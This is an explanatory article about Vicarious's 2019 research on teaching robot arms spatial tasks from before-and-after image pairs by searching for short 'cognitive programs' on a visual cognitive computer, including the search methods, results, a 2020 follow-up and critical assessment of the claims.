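# Cognitive programs: Vicarious's 2019 work on teaching robots tasks from pairs of images

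## The problem: telling a robot what to do with before-and-after pictures

*Beyond imitation* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Lin and colleagues, 2019) described a way to teach a robot a task by showing it a few pairs of diagrams instead of demonstrating the task. Each pair consists of a "before" picture and an "after" picture. A computer searches for a short program that turns every "before" into its "after", and a robot arm then runs that program on real objects. This "cognitive program" is a sequence of elementary steps of seeing, attending, imagining and moving. The system found programs for 535 of 546 test tasks. The researchers ran a few of these programs on two robot arms that had received no demonstration of the task and no training for it, hence "zero-shot task transfer" in the paper's full title. The paper appeared in *Science Robotics* on 16 January 2019, following a preprint of the same name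 posted on 6 December 2018.

All four authors worked at Vicarious, a San Francisco Bay Area company founded to build software on the computational principles of the brain. One of them, Dileep George, had started it with D. Scott Phoenix in 2010. Alphabet, Google's parent company, bought Vicarious in 2022 and split it up, which the newsletter Import AI (2022) found slightly strange. Phoenix and the larger group joined Alphabet's robotics company Intrinsic, while a smaller team, according to Intrinsic's *Mission momentum*, went with George to the AI laboratory DeepMind. George and Lázaro-Gredilla left Google DeepMind in early 2026 to work on brain-inspired AI at the research organisation Astera, as McCaleb (2026) announced in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*.

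### How robots learned tasks in 2019

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues contrast their method with the two usual ways of instructing a robot. One was to specify by hand where each object should go and in what pose, which they call tedious. The other was imitation learning, which they describe as a predominant approach. A person demonstrates the task by guiding the arm by hand or operating it remotely, and a learning algorithm turns the recordings into a policy, a mapping from camera images to the arm's next action. Collecting enough recordings takes a lot of time, so some researchers had developed "one-shot" methods that try to learn a working policy from a single demonstration.

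Vicarious's 2019 paper argues that a policy that ties actions directly to image frames copies the motions but misses their purpose. It often fails when the objects differ in size, shape, appearance or position from those in the demonstration, or when the background clutter or lighting changes. It also tends to learn incidental details of the demonstration. One then-recent method generalised further by building an intermediate representation from a demonstration, but it still needed a demonstration for every variation of the task, as well as a large annotated set of examples.

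Their sharpest case against demonstration is the task of arranging small circles into one big circle. Someone who has pushed the first few into place has given the learner very little to go on, since the half-finished arrangement could be the start of almost anything. A picture of the finished ring gives the goal away at once. (A demonstration ends with a finished ring too, of course, so the objection applies mainly to learners that copy step by step and make no special use of the last frame.)

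This is a view of the field in 2019 from researchers with a rival method. Their experiments compare only versions of their own system and don't test an imitation learner on the same tasks, so the contrast relies on other groups' published work. Robot learning has also advanced a long way since then. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) presents Google DeepMind's work on robots with whole-body control, fine dexterity and teamwork, a far broader ambition than moving blocks around on a table.

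### From image pairs to a program

IKEA and LEGO print assembly instructions without words because customers everywhere can look at two successive drawings and work out what to do in between. *A Thought is a Program* (2019), Vicarious's post for general readers, poses a simpler version of this problem for a robot. A bin holds some red objects and some green ones, and the robot should stack the red ones up the right side and line up the green ones along the bottom. The same instruction has to work on the next bin, which will hold a different number of objects, with other shapes, in other places. Even a young child could get the idea from one picture of the bin before and one after. For harder tasks, a person might need two or three pairs, but never thousands.

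The most literal way to describe an image pair is to list the pixels that changed. For the bin, the list would say that a patch near the middle went from red to the background colour, that a patch at the right edge went from background to red, and so on for every object. This list reproduces the "after" picture perfectly from that one "before" picture. But if the red block lies a little lower in the second bin, and there are three green blocks instead of two, applying the list would erase a patch that is partly empty floor, leave a slice of the red block behind, and miss the third green block. A robot also could not carry out the list, because it can move objects but not recolour them.

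A description that still works when the bin changes has to mention objects, colours and places relative to the bin, as the sentence "stack the red objects on the right" does. In this work, a concept is a rule of this kind for rearranging or recolouring objects, which turns every "before" image of a task into its "after" image. The English sentence is a convenient label for the rule, but Vicarious argues that language is not necessary for representing many concepts and sometimes not sufficient. A robot given the sentence would still have to connect "red" and "on the right" with things in front of its camera.

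The learning problem can then be put exactly. The system receives *n* image pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), all illustrating the same concept. It has to find a program *p* such that

p(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i from 1 to n,

where p(x) is the image that results from running *p* on the image x. The program runs on a simulated machine with 24 primitive instructions, the visual cognitive computer (VCC). Once the system has found *p*, it applies the program to scenes outside the examples, which may be new diagrams or a camera's view of a real table. Nothing in the pairs names the concept, and no picture shows the stages between "before" and "after", so the system has to work out how many steps the task takes as well as which features of the scene matter.

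A program can match all the examples and still capture the wrong concept. If every red object in the training pictures were a square, and no green one was, "stack the squares on the right" would produce the same correct outputs as "stack the red objects on the right", but it would fail on the first red triangle. Additional pairs can rule out such coincidences. The choice of programming language also helps. If its instructions deal with objects, colours and directions rather than single pixels, the search cannot return the pixel list.

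Vicarious deliberately limits the work to spatial tasks. Image pairs can also show a numerical rule, but people do not grasp such a rule at a glance. Vicarious gives the example of the sequence 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 6, whose next member is hard to predict without years of training. The company concludes that the concepts people find easy are a small subset of all possible concepts. It hypothesises that human concepts are programs that run on a mental computer whose design favours spatial concepts.

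### Tabletop world and its 546 concepts

The test bed is tabletop world, a simplified flat setting of coloured shapes on a table. Objects move only by sliding along the surface, and a sliding object stops when it hits another object or the boundary of the workspace. A "stack" here is a row of shapes that touch one another on the table top, so gravity plays no part. Because sliding objects stop on contact, an instruction to push a shape until it hits something will bring shapes of any size together without anyone calculating a distance.

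Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues defined 546 concepts in this world. In one, the leftmost object has to move to the top. In another, the object near the centre has to move until it touches the only other object in the scene. Others involve sorting shapes by colour to opposite sides or arranging small circles in a ring. They also wrote a program by hand for every concept, and the length of these programs, from 4 to 23 instructions, gives a rough scale of difficulty.

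The hand-written programs establish beforehand that the VCC's instructions can express each of the 546 concepts. Vicarious also says it used tabletop world both to guide the machine's design and to evaluate it. A high score therefore shows that the search is good at finding programs already known to exist. It is much weaker evidence about tasks that someone else might think up, which the 24 instructions may not be able to express.

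The researchers chose tabletop world over Raven's progressive matrices, a more familiar intelligence test in which the test-taker sees a grid of patterns with one missing and picks the pattern that completes it. They rejected the matrices mainly because nobody can say exactly what prior knowledge people use to solve them. Success may draw on the whole experience of a young adult, including a mature visual system's ability to reason about overlapping or transparent shapes. In tabletop world, the regularities that allow a rule to carry over to new scenes are few and well understood, so a failure is easier to interpret. The standard matrices are also multiple-choice, whereas a robot at a table has to produce the arrangement itself. And any tabletop concept can be set up physically in an unlimited number of ways, with whatever objects are at hand, so the researchers could take the same concept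 from a diagram to a real robot arm. They also object to datasets that score a system on pixel-accurate reconstruction, because a concept is schematic and a test of it should tolerate large differences in appearance.

### The ideas behind cognitive programs

The idea that seeing might involve running something like a program was 35 years old by then. In *Visual Routines*, Ullman (1983) observed that people perceive complicated spatial relations immediately and seemingly without effort, but he thought this ease was deceptive. He proposed that the visual system assembles routines from a small, fixed set of basic operations, such as shifting the focus of processing, tracing a boundary or marking a location, which can yield an unbounded variety of routines. The VCC's instruction set is designed the same way.

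Ballard, Hayhoe and colleagues (1997), in *Deictic codes for the embodiment of cognition*, added the idea that people can use their gaze in place of some memory. "Deictic" means pointing. When someone looks at a cup and reaches for it, the brain does not need to hold the cup's coordinates because the gaze already marks the place, much as a pointer in a computer's memory stands in for the data it refers to. Their example is a simulated robot that learned to pick up a green block with another block on top of it. The program has seven steps: look at green, look at the top of whatever is there, pick up, look somewhere on the table, put down, look at green again, pick up. Without coordinates, the program does not depend on where the blocks stand. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues name these block tasks as an inspiration for tabletop world.

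Two other sources concern what concepts are made of. Barsalou (1999), in *Perceptual symbol systems*, argued against the assumption that the mind thinks in "amodal" symbols, which don't resemble what they stand for, just as the word "chair" doesn't resemble a chair. In Barsalou's theory, attention picks out components of an experience, memory stores them, and the brain later partly reactivates the same sensory and motor areas to simulate the thing in its absence. Having a concept, on this view, means being able to run such simulations. Research on image schemas similarly treats spatial concepts as sketchy imaginings that leave out irrelevant detail. Mandler and Pagán Cánovas, in *On defining image schemas*, distinguish spatial primitives, the first building blocks of infants' concepts, from image schemas, which are simple spatial stories built from those primitives. Vicarious's 2019 paper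 cites this work as the reason for starting with objects and spatial relations and leaving everything else for later.

The Vicarious researchers had two sketches of the machine itself to work from. *The human Turing machine* (Zylberberg, Dehaene and colleagues, 2011) outlines a theory of how the brain might string single operations together into mental programs. In this theory, each step is a massively parallel computation whose result feeds a slow system that selects one next step at a time. *Cognitive programs* (Tsotsos and Kruijne, 2014) updates Ullman's routines with three decades of research on attention. It distinguishes "methods", general recipes such as how to search a scene, from "scripts", the executable versions the visual system makes by tuning a method to the task, for instance by filling in what to search for. Its operations are finer than Ullman's, so tracing a boundary becomes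 a program in its own right. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues cite this paper for the name "cognitive programs", although Ballard and colleagues had used the phrase in 1997. Tsotsos and Kruijne meant programs that direct visual attention, whereas Vicarious's programs also move a hand.

Vicarious's 2019 paper says that these sketches supplied requirements and rough block diagrams but no computational models. That is fair to the two proposals for a mental machine, but less so to the wider tradition. Ballard's block-lifter ran in simulation, and Tsotsos and Kruijne themselves list systems that used visual routines to answer questions about blocks, drive vehicles and control a robot's camera. Vicarious set out to add a single working machine with vision, imagination and a hand, on which a search could discover the programs from image pairs.

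## The visual cognitive computer and how its programs express concepts

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues suppose that human concepts are programs on a mental computer. If so, that computer's design could explain why people find the red and green bin easy and the number sequence hard, because every computer makes some programs short and others long. An ordinary processor adds two numbers in a single instruction but needs a good deal of code to push one shape across a picture until it touches another. A machine with built-in instructions for looking, attending and moving things can do the push in one instruction but may have no simple program for addition. If the mind is a machine of that kind, people should find spatial rules easy but struggle with number rules.

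A computer built along the same lines should be able to learn spatial concepts from a few image pairs, because the programs that express them are short and there are far fewer short programs to try than long ones. The VCC is Vicarious's attempt to build such a computer.

### The parts of the machine

The vision hierarchy takes in an image and returns a list of objects. In *A Model of Fast Concept Inference with Object-Factorized Cognitive Programs* (2020), a follow-up to the 2019 paper, Sawyer, Lázaro-Gredilla and George list five features for each object: size, horizontal position, vertical position, shape (square, circle, line, diamond, triangle or star) and colour (red, green, blue or yellow). The list leaves out most of the picture, including the objects' exact outlines. When the machine needs an outline, for instance to work out where two shapes will touch, it fetches it from the lower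 levels of the hierarchy. Many neural networks of the time instead compressed the whole image into a fixed code, and every later step could use only that code.

The model for this component was the Recursive Cortical Network, which Vicarious had already used to break CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out bots. Vicarious's *Common Sense, Cortex, and CAPTCHA* (2017) reports that the network was 66.6% accurate on Google's reCAPTCHA and needed 300 times less training data than rivals without built-in assumptions on a test of reading text in natural scenes. The network is generative, meaning it can produce images of objects as well as recognise them. It also treats an object's shape separately from its surface, and the object separately from the background, so it can recognise a triangle even when the triangle is striped and lying on a wooden table. Vicarious built in these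 distinctions beforehand and calls them "scaffolding".

A dynamics model predicts what happens when objects move. It draws on Schema Networks, a 2017 Vicarious system that models the world as objects that affect one another. In tabletop world, the dynamics model is needed mostly to predict where a sliding shape will stop.

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues assumed that both components had finished learning before the first image pair arrived. Their count of the few examples needed to learn a concept therefore excludes whatever taught the machine to pick out a triangle. The comparison with people is not unfair, since an adult reading an IKEA leaflet also relies on years of seeing. But the claim is much smaller than saying the machine learned a task from five pictures alone.

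The VCC also has a simulated eye, a hand and an attention controller. The eye first fixates on the centre of the image. The attention controller can limit the machine to objects of one shape or colour, and it marks the object that the next action will affect. The hand moves objects on a real table or on the imagination blackboard, a working copy of the scene. While searching for a program, the system uses only the blackboard, so wrong guesses don't disturb real objects. As a biological precedent, Vicarious cites experiments in which monkeys appeared to use their visual cortex as a temporary buffer for a sequence of imagined operations.

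Three smaller memories hold the list of objects, the list of colours and the history of past fixations. The order of the object list matters a great deal. The object nearest the point of fixation comes first, and the order changes whenever the eye moves.

### Why small memories leave fewer choices

In an ordinary computer, a program can store any value in any register, a small general-purpose storage slot, and fetch it later. This makes an unknown program harder to find, because the search must also determine which registers each instruction reads and writes. The VCC's designers made most of these choices in advance by tying each memory to particular instructions. For example, according to Vicarious's patent on the machine, *Method and system for machine concept understanding* (2023), instructions for the eye read only the fixation history, and instructions for the hand write only to the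 blackboard. An instruction such as "move the hand to the point of fixation" needs no address, since there is only one such point.

Instructions that don't have to name registers leave far fewer programs to search. The VCC has 24 instructions, or 36 by Sawyer and colleagues' count if every choice of colour, shape or place makes a separate instruction. If each of the 24 had to name one of eight registers to read and one to write, there would be 24 × 8 × 8 = 1,536 options at every step. A search through all ten-step programs would then face about 7 × 10³¹ candidates, compared with about 4 × 10¹⁵ with 36 options. Both numbers are too large for trial and error alone, but the smaller one is a much better starting point for a clever search.

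The drawback is that a program can store only the kinds of information for which the designers provided a memory. It can move the eye back to an earlier position, but it has nowhere to keep a running total.

### The 24 instructions

*Method and system for machine concept understanding* describes what each instruction does. They fall into five groups, according to the part of the machine they control:

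| Part | Number | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Vision hierarchy | 4 | Split the scene into objects; attend to the current object in the list; fill the attended object with a given colour; imagine an object of a given shape |
| Object list | 3 | Go to the next object; start a loop; end a loop |
| Fixation | 5 | Look at the attended object, at a named place such as "left" or "top", at a teacher's pointer, at the previous place in the fixation history, or at the next one |
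| Attention | 3 | Consider only objects of a given shape; consider only objects of a given colour; consider all objects again |
| Hand | 9 | Move left, right, up or down; move to the attended object, the point of fixation or the pointer; grab; release |

The hand moves in a straight line, carrying whatever it holds, and stops if that object hits another. A loop repeats its instructions for each object under consideration, so the same program can handle three red squares or seven. Every loop must include the instruction to go to the next object, which keeps it from running forever.

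The machine stops with an error when it reaches a sequence of instructions that makes no sense, such as grabbing when the hand is already full. In their preprint, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues compare this to how a body rules out certain movements. These errors help the search, which can then drop every longer program that begins with the same instructions.

None of the 24 instructions counts, compares two quantities or chooses between two courses of action, so even an easily understood task such as "move the red objects if there are more of them than green ones" has no obvious translation into them.

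### Four programs

The simplest of the four examples makes the central object touch the only other object in the scene. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues wrote this program by hand to show how the machine works. The program splits the scene into objects and attends to the first one in the list, which is the central object because the eye starts at the centre. The hand moves there and grabs it. The program then attends to the next object and moves the hand towards it until the held object bumps into it and stops. The program specifies no colour, shape or coordinate, so it works just as well for a star and a circle as for two squares. The machine looks up the objects' outlines only at the last step, which depends on them.

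The search found the other three programs itself. One task is to move the left-most object to the top. The VCC has no instruction for "left-most", but it can look left, which moves the object nearest to the gaze to the front of the list. The program then attends to that object, grabs it and moves the hand up. This only approximates "left-most", because an object in the top left corner could be further from the gaze than one that lies slightly further right but level with it.

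A harder task requires memory. The central object has to move to the right edge, and the other object has to take its old place. By the time the hand is ready to move the second object, nothing in the scene marks where the first one used to be. Sawyer and colleagues list the steps of a close variant, in which the central object goes to the upper left corner instead:

1. Split the scene into objects.
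2. Attend to the first object, the central one.
3. Look at it.
4. Move the hand to it.
5. Grab it.
6. Move the hand up.
7. Move the hand left.
8. Release the object.
9. Go to the next object.
10. Attend to it.
11. Move the hand to it.
12. Grab it.
13. Move the hand to the point of fixation.

The eye does not move after step 3, so at step 13 it is still pointing at the empty spot. Without step 3, the machine would have no record of that spot. In the program that the search found for the right-edge task, the eye also stays behind while the hand carries the object away.

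Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues stress that the instruction names are for human readers and mean nothing to the system, which had to discover this use of the gaze by trying out programs. That is true, but the designers had made this use easy to find. Ballard and colleagues had already described gaze as a substitute for memory in 1997, and the VCC has an instruction that moves the hand to wherever the eye is looking.

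The last example arranges small circles in a ring. The program first creates an imaginary large circle, which appears in neither the "before" nor the "after" picture. The machine draws this circle on the blackboard and flags it as imaginary, but otherwise treats it as a solid object. A loop then pushes each small circle in turn towards the large one until it hits the edge and stops, which leaves the small circles in a ring. A rule about visible objects alone could not have led to this solution.

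### Does the mind work this way?

These programs look rather like the way a person might describe doing the tasks. That resemblance is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because the researchers designed it in. They chose the instructions by hand, guided by cognitive science, and then adjusted the instructions and the machine together to make programs short and easy to find. According to their preprint, they settled the design only once it gave "adequate support for program learning". They also preferred a language of step-by-step commands partly because they found it "subjectively more adequate" for describing thought. Because they tuned the machine until it learned spatial concepts easily, it would do so whether or not the mind resembles it.

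In *Towards a universal language of concepts*, a survey written in 2022 and posted in September 2026, Parab (2026) objects to such tailored languages for a different reason. Parab argues that choosing the primitives for one domain makes the search efficient but the language rigid, whereas people learn concepts of every sort. Combinatory logic, at the opposite extreme, can build any function from two basic operations, but Parab concedes that the search space then becomes so large that researchers end up restricting their tests to particular domains. Parab identifies a real drawback of the VCC but doesn't offer a better alternative.

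The survey also makes a mistake that suggests the VCC needed far more data than it did. Parab writes that the model was trained on 546 examples of concepts "and their respective programs". There were actually 546 concepts, each with its own small set of image pairs (fewer than ten, according to Sawyer and colleagues), and the system had to find the programs. The 2019 search did not learn from the hand-written programs.

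Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues anticipated the complaint about arbitrary choices. They replied that any starting point will look arbitrary, and that the only remedy is to pick one, build it and refine it, as engineers do when they choose the registers and instructions of a new microprocessor. They thought it unlikely that all their detailed choices were right, but expected the interplay of vision, imagery, memory, attention and action to survive. They also suggested that a later machine might learn some of its primitives by interacting with its surroundings. *Neuro-Symbolic Concepts* (2025) moves some way in that direction, describing agents that keep acquiring new concepts for objects, relations and actions, each of them part program and part neural network.

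The reply is a convincing defence of an engineering method. It is less convincing as support for the claim about human concepts, which needs evidence from humans, because the 2019 paper contains no experiment on people. The paper's tests also omit number rules, the supposedly hard side of the contrast that the hypothesis starts from. Even the follow-up leaves open whether cognitive programs accurately model human thought.

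Such experiments are feasible. Rule, Campero and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Learning as Program Learning*, had people learn rules about lists in two online games and compared them with a model that searches for programs. In one experiment, the model matched people's overall performance and their trial-by-trial progress. In the other, it correctly predicted that people would do better when the examples came in a planned order than in a random one. A similar study of tabletop world could show people the same image pairs and test whether concepts with longer VCC programs take people longer to grasp.

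Swapping the positions of two objects takes 23 instructions on the visual cognitive computer (VCC), and Sawyer and colleagues call it the most difficult concept in the set. The program has to temporarily move one object to the bottom, keep both old positions in the fixation history and go back and forth between them. Yet most people would probably recognise a swap from a single pair of pictures. If human concepts are programs, the mind presumably has a much shorter one for swapping.

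## Finding the program: search, learning and results

A system that simply tried every program in turn would never reach the 23-instruction swap. With N instructions to choose from at each step, there are about N^L programs of length L. For 24 instructions and 12 steps, that comes to 3.7 × 10¹⁶. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues could search a million programs in about ten minutes on one processor core, so the 12-step programs would take around 700,000 years. Programs of four steps number only about 330,000, or three minutes' work. (These figures leave out the colours, shapes and places that some instructions need, which make matters worse.)

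A failed attempt also doesn't show where to search next. The system checks only whether a program reproduces every "after" picture, so a program that places four out of five objects correctly scores the same as one that does nothing. The search therefore needs another way to guess which programs to try first.

### Learning from the easy concepts

Dechter, Malmaud and colleagues (2013), in *Bootstrap Learning via Modular Concept Discovery*, compare this predicament to building an adder from a box of parts without knowing anything about electronics. Nearly every attempt will fail, and the builder will learn very little from the failures. Their explore-compress algorithm solves a few easy problems by brute force, extracts what the solutions have in common and uses it to guide the search for solutions to harder ones. In tests on algebraic formulas and logic circuits, it solved almost no problems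 in the first round but many soon afterwards.

The starting set on the VCC contained 16 concepts. The system fitted a probability model to their programs and searched again, trying the most probable programs first until it had used up its search budget for each concept. It then refitted the model to all the programs found so far and began another round. The first round brought the total to 107 concepts, and later rounds found longer programs that earlier rounds had missed.

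The model is a Markov chain, in which the probability of each instruction depends only on the instruction before it. For a program x with steps x₁, x₂, …, x_L, the last of which is always an end marker,

log p(x) = log p(x₁) + Σ log p(xᵢ₊₁ | xᵢ), summed over i from 1 to L − 1.

A program of three instructions might split the scene into objects, attend to the first object, and fill it with a colour. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a program starts by splitting the scene with probability 0.9, that attending follows splitting with probability 0.5, that filling follows attending with probability 0.2, and that a program ends after filling with probability 0.5. The product of these probabilities is 0.045, and its negative natural logarithm, 3.10, is the program's description length.

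Suppose the last instruction is instead "look at the attended object", and that looking follows attending with probability 0.1 and ends a program with probability 0.02. The product then falls to 0.0009 and the description length rises to 7.01. The system would try the colouring program long before this one, which is sensible because a program that only looks at something leaves the picture unchanged.

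The system estimates the probability that one instruction follows another by counting how often this happens in the programs it has found and adding a small constant to every count. Without the constant, any transition missing from the early programs would have a probability of zero, and the search could never find a program that needs it.

A program's description length is the sum of the lengths of its steps, so the system can calculate the longest description its budget allows before it runs any programs. It then searches all the programs below that limit, one branch at a time. When programs start with the same instructions, this order lets it save the machine's state after those instructions and run only the new ones. It finishes the search even if it finds a solution early, because another solution may have a shorter description.

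Alternating between search and learning also works when a far more powerful system, a language model, writes the programs. Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025), in *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*, used Python instead of a hand-made instruction set and trained the model on the results of its own search. Their system solved 52% of the public test set of ARC-AGI, a collection of puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids.

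### Cutting down the options

Sawyer and colleagues say that pruning programs that crash is the most effective of the 2019 shortcuts, because typically more than half of the possible transitions between instructions are never valid. Halving the options at each of 12 steps leaves about one program in 4,000 to check.

Subroutines instead reduce the number of steps. When a sequence of instructions recurs in the known programs, the system can turn it into a single new instruction. A 12-step program made of three four-step subroutines would then require only three choices. Each definition adds to the total description length, so a subroutine has to occur often enough to offset the length of its definition. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues explain in their preprint that if definitions were not counted, the best compression would be to make every known program its own subroutine, which would not help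 with new concepts.

Subroutines helped the Markov chain only modestly. *DreamCoder* (2020), which describes another system that builds a library of reusable functions, suggests a reason: a library makes the search shallower but also broader, because each new function adds an option at every step.

Argument prediction means guessing which colours and shapes a program's instructions refer to. If something green disappears from one place in every image pair and reappears in another, the program probably includes green as an argument. A neural network makes these guesses for three instructions: consider only objects of a given shape, consider only objects of a given colour, and fill an object with a given colour. To train it, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues listed all valid programs of up to six instructions, discarded those that changed nothing or contained an unnecessary argument, and generated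 ten examples for each remaining program. The network receives the examples as coarse 15 × 15 grids that record what is where and what has changed.

These guesses become part of the description length. In the colouring example, choosing yellow from four equally likely colours would add 1.39 to the total. If the network gave yellow a probability of 0.9, the choice would add only 0.11. The search also skips any instruction whose possible arguments have a total probability below 0.55 according to the network. This saves a great deal of time, but one bad guess can stop the search from finding the right program.

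The network does not predict which shape to imagine or which named place to look at, so the search has to try the possible shapes one by one. A teacher can point to the place, which is the "fixation guidance" in the results below.

### What the 2019 search found

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues varied these ingredients and counted how many of the 546 concepts the system could learn:

| Setting | Search budget (programs) | Concepts found |
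|---|---|---|
| Best combination, including fixation guidance | 1 million | 535 |
| Best combination, including fixation guidance | 0.5 million | 526 |
| With argument prediction and subroutines | 1 million | 526 |
| Without argument prediction | 1 million | 150 |
| Markov chain | 1 million | 525 |
| Instruction frequencies only | 1 million | 0 new, or 7 new with subroutines |
| With fixation guidance | 0.4 million | 524 |
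| Without fixation guidance | 0.4 million | 148 |

The headline figure of 535 was therefore reached with help from a teacher who pointed to the right places. The search budget behind it is also uncertain. The published paper gives 1 million programs, but Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues gave 3 million in the preprint, as did Vicarious in its post for general readers. At ten minutes per million, the search would take ten minutes per concept with the smaller budget and half an hour with the larger one.

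Argument prediction made a very large difference, even though it removes at most a third of the options at each step, from 36 to 24 by Sawyer and colleagues' count. Over 12 steps, a one-third reduction each time makes the search about 130 times smaller. With the network's guesses, the system found programs of up to 18 instructions, compared with at most 12 without them.

The order of instructions mattered even more. A model that uses only frequencies can capture that grabbing is common, but not that it tends to follow moving the hand to an object. When Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues raised the search budget to 3 million programs, this model found 41 new concepts, and subroutines added another 61. Subroutines helped the frequency model much more than they helped the Markov chain, because it had no other way to capture which instructions tend to follow others.

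Apart from the frequency model's, the totals are all either close to 150 or above 520, probably because the explore-compress loop learns from the programs it has already found. A search that finds too few in the first rounds has little to learn from and stalls, while a slightly better one finds programs increasingly quickly and ends up with nearly all of them. This would also explain why fixation guidance raised the total from 148 to 524. The effect was greatest at a budget of 0.4 million, where the unaided search had apparently found almost enough programs to keep improving, so it is a poor guide to how much pointing would help in general.

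The system needed few examples. Its learning curve flattened after five image pairs, although the researchers plotted it only for the 107 concepts from the first round, which were presumably among the easier ones. With fewer pairs, coincidences can mislead the search. One concept was to move the yellow triangle to the middle, but in the first two pairs the yellow triangle also happened to be the one nearest the centre. The search settled on a wrong program with three pairs and found the right one with four.

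The 98% success rate probably doesn't cover the simple red and green bin task that opens the 2019 paper. Sawyer and colleagues report that the original search missed most concepts of this type, which involve stacking varying numbers of two kinds of object. Because even a child could grasp the task, this shortcoming is more serious than the small number of missed concepts suggests.

### Solving one object at a time

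Sawyer, then at the California Institute of Technology, worked with Lázaro-Gredilla and George on a better search. They saw two weaknesses in the old one. Most of its shortcuts reduced the options at each step but not the number of steps, so the amount of searching still grew exponentially with program length. It also used the "after" pictures only to check finished programs, whereas a person would compare the two pictures and aim for one part of the result at a time.

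The search runs until a program gets at least one object right in every image pair, then continues from that program to handle another object. If k objects are independent and each need the same number of instructions, the number of programs to try falls from about N^L to about k·N^(L/k), where N is the number of available instructions and L is the program's length. With 24 instructions, 12 steps and two objects, it falls from 3.7 × 10¹⁶ to 3.8 × 10⁸, a factor of nearly a hundred million.

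Sawyer and colleagues use the programs to match objects across the image pairs. If the same program correctly places an object in every pair, those objects probably play the same role in the concept. To choose an object in advance and then search for a program that moves it, the system would first need to know how the concept identifies that object. If a concept moves one object to the left, for example, the object could be the red one, the round one or the one nearest the centre.

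To protect the progress made so far, the search also abandons any program that disturbs an object already in its final state. An object counts as being in its final state only once the hand has let go of it.

Some concepts are harder to divide into parts. For example, a later step may need the gaze to mark where an object used to be, but a program that only has to move the object does not need to look at it first. Loops cause a similar problem because the instruction that starts a loop must come before the steps it repeats, which the search has already fixed. Sawyer and colleagues therefore added program mutation, an idea from directed evolution, in which protein engineers repeatedly alter a molecule and select the best variants.

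Mutation begins if the search has solved at least one object but has used more than a tenth of its budget without finishing. The system tries every valid program it can make by inserting, deleting, changing or transposing one instruction in the current program, and keeps those that get at least as many objects right. When it inserts the start of a loop, it also tries the end of the loop at every later position. This lets the search add a missing glance or loop to the middle of a program that already partly works.

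The new search found 534 concepts with a budget of 4,000 programs each and a median time of one minute. Sawyer and colleagues report that the original search found 526, with a budget of 3 million programs and a time of 30 minutes. They present the 534 as an improvement in accuracy, but the best result in 2019 was 535. The real advance is in efficiency, with a budget 750 times smaller. The time fell only 30-fold, even though the new search had eight laptop cores available and the 2019 timing was for one. Sawyer and colleagues attribute the smaller gain in speed to code they had not tried to optimise.

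Part of the reduction also came from information that a learner would not have. To speed up testing, the researchers gave a probability of zero to every transition that none of the 546 concepts needs, which required knowing the solutions. They also fitted the Markov chain to 16 short programs written by hand, and supplied the fixation points. They defend the zeros as an approximation of what the chain would have learned over several rounds. The chain would have learned to avoid most useless transitions, but only after the search had found many of the programs without the zeros. The researchers report no run without this help, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 750-fold reduction comes from solving objects one at a time.

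### Is one minute "human-level"?

In their abstract, Sawyer and colleagues claim "human-level inference speed". They base the comparison on Raven's matrices, for which they say people have 40 minutes to identify 46 concepts, or about 52 seconds each. That limit is for a different and often harder kind of puzzle, which the 2019 team had decided not to use as a test bed. No one timed people on the tabletop concepts. A person may well need only a few seconds to see that the left-most object has moved to the top, in which case a minute would be slow by human standards.

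Better evidence would come from timing people on tasks for which researchers can also measure the search. Zhao, Sansone and colleagues (2026) did this in *Online library learning in human visual puzzle solving*, with 30 people who rebuilt patterns on a grid from simple shapes and operations. The median time was 44 seconds per pattern, but that includes building the pattern on screen, so it cannot serve as the missing benchmark either. More usefully, people took longer on patterns for which a computer model had to examine more programs, while the length of the shortest program did not reliably predict their time. A study of the VCC as a model of human thought should therefore compare people's times with both the size of the VCC's search and the length of its programs.

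People in this experiment also relied heavily on saved parts. All but two of them stored intermediate patterns, and by the last puzzle 87% of their steps used one. The model without a library solved only the first six of the 14 patterns. Subroutines helped the VCC so little that Sawyer and colleagues switched them off, which suggests that the VCC's search differs from human problem-solving in at least this respect.

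### Twelve failures and what explains them

The original search returned either a complete program or nothing, so its output gave no indication of why it had failed. When the new search fails, it still returns its best partial program, which a researcher can compare with the hand-written solution. Sawyer and colleagues used these partial programs to sort their 12 unsolved concepts into four groups.

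In six failures, the search mistook one object for another. In one of them, the central object has to move to the upper left corner and the other object has to take its place, but both are identical red squares. The "after" picture still has a red square at the centre, so the search treats the central one as finished from the start. It then rejects any program that moves that square, because a rule forbids disturbing finished objects. Giving every object an identity number in the examples, or relaxing the rule, would probably solve the problem.

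In two other cases, the search dealt with the objects in the wrong order. In one, the concept was to make the green object touch the red one and then turn the red one yellow. Recolouring takes fewer steps than moving, so the search recoloured the red object first. But the red colour identified the object to be touched, and once it was gone, the network's predictions about which colours to attend to no longer fitted the scene.

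Two concepts, including the swap, needed a larger budget. The swap takes 15 instructions to get even one object to its final place, so dividing the task by object hardly shortens the search. Sawyer and colleagues expect a budget of around 500,000 programs to be enough, because the original search found all programs of length 16 within that budget.

The last two failures came from argument prediction. For the concept "make the star touch the circle", the network gave the star an extremely low probability, so the search never reached the right program. The researchers could trace the fault to this probability but could not explain why the network had produced it. The readable programs had helped them diagnose the other failures and propose repairs, but for these two they could suggest only a better network.

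## From diagrams to robot arms: tests, limits and later work

A program that reproduces a handful of training images may still encode the wrong rule, so Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues tested each program on 50 new images of its concept. They varied the background and the number, type, position and appearance of the objects. Every program succeeded on every image. If the test covered all 535 learned concepts, the total was 26,750 images.

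One of the concepts was to move the topmost object to the left and the blue object to the top. A program for this can look towards the top, pick up the nearest object, carry it left, and then do something similar with the blue object. These steps work on a white or patterned background, and with three objects or seven. A correct program should therefore succeed in a new scene once the vision hierarchy produces a correct list of the objects in it.

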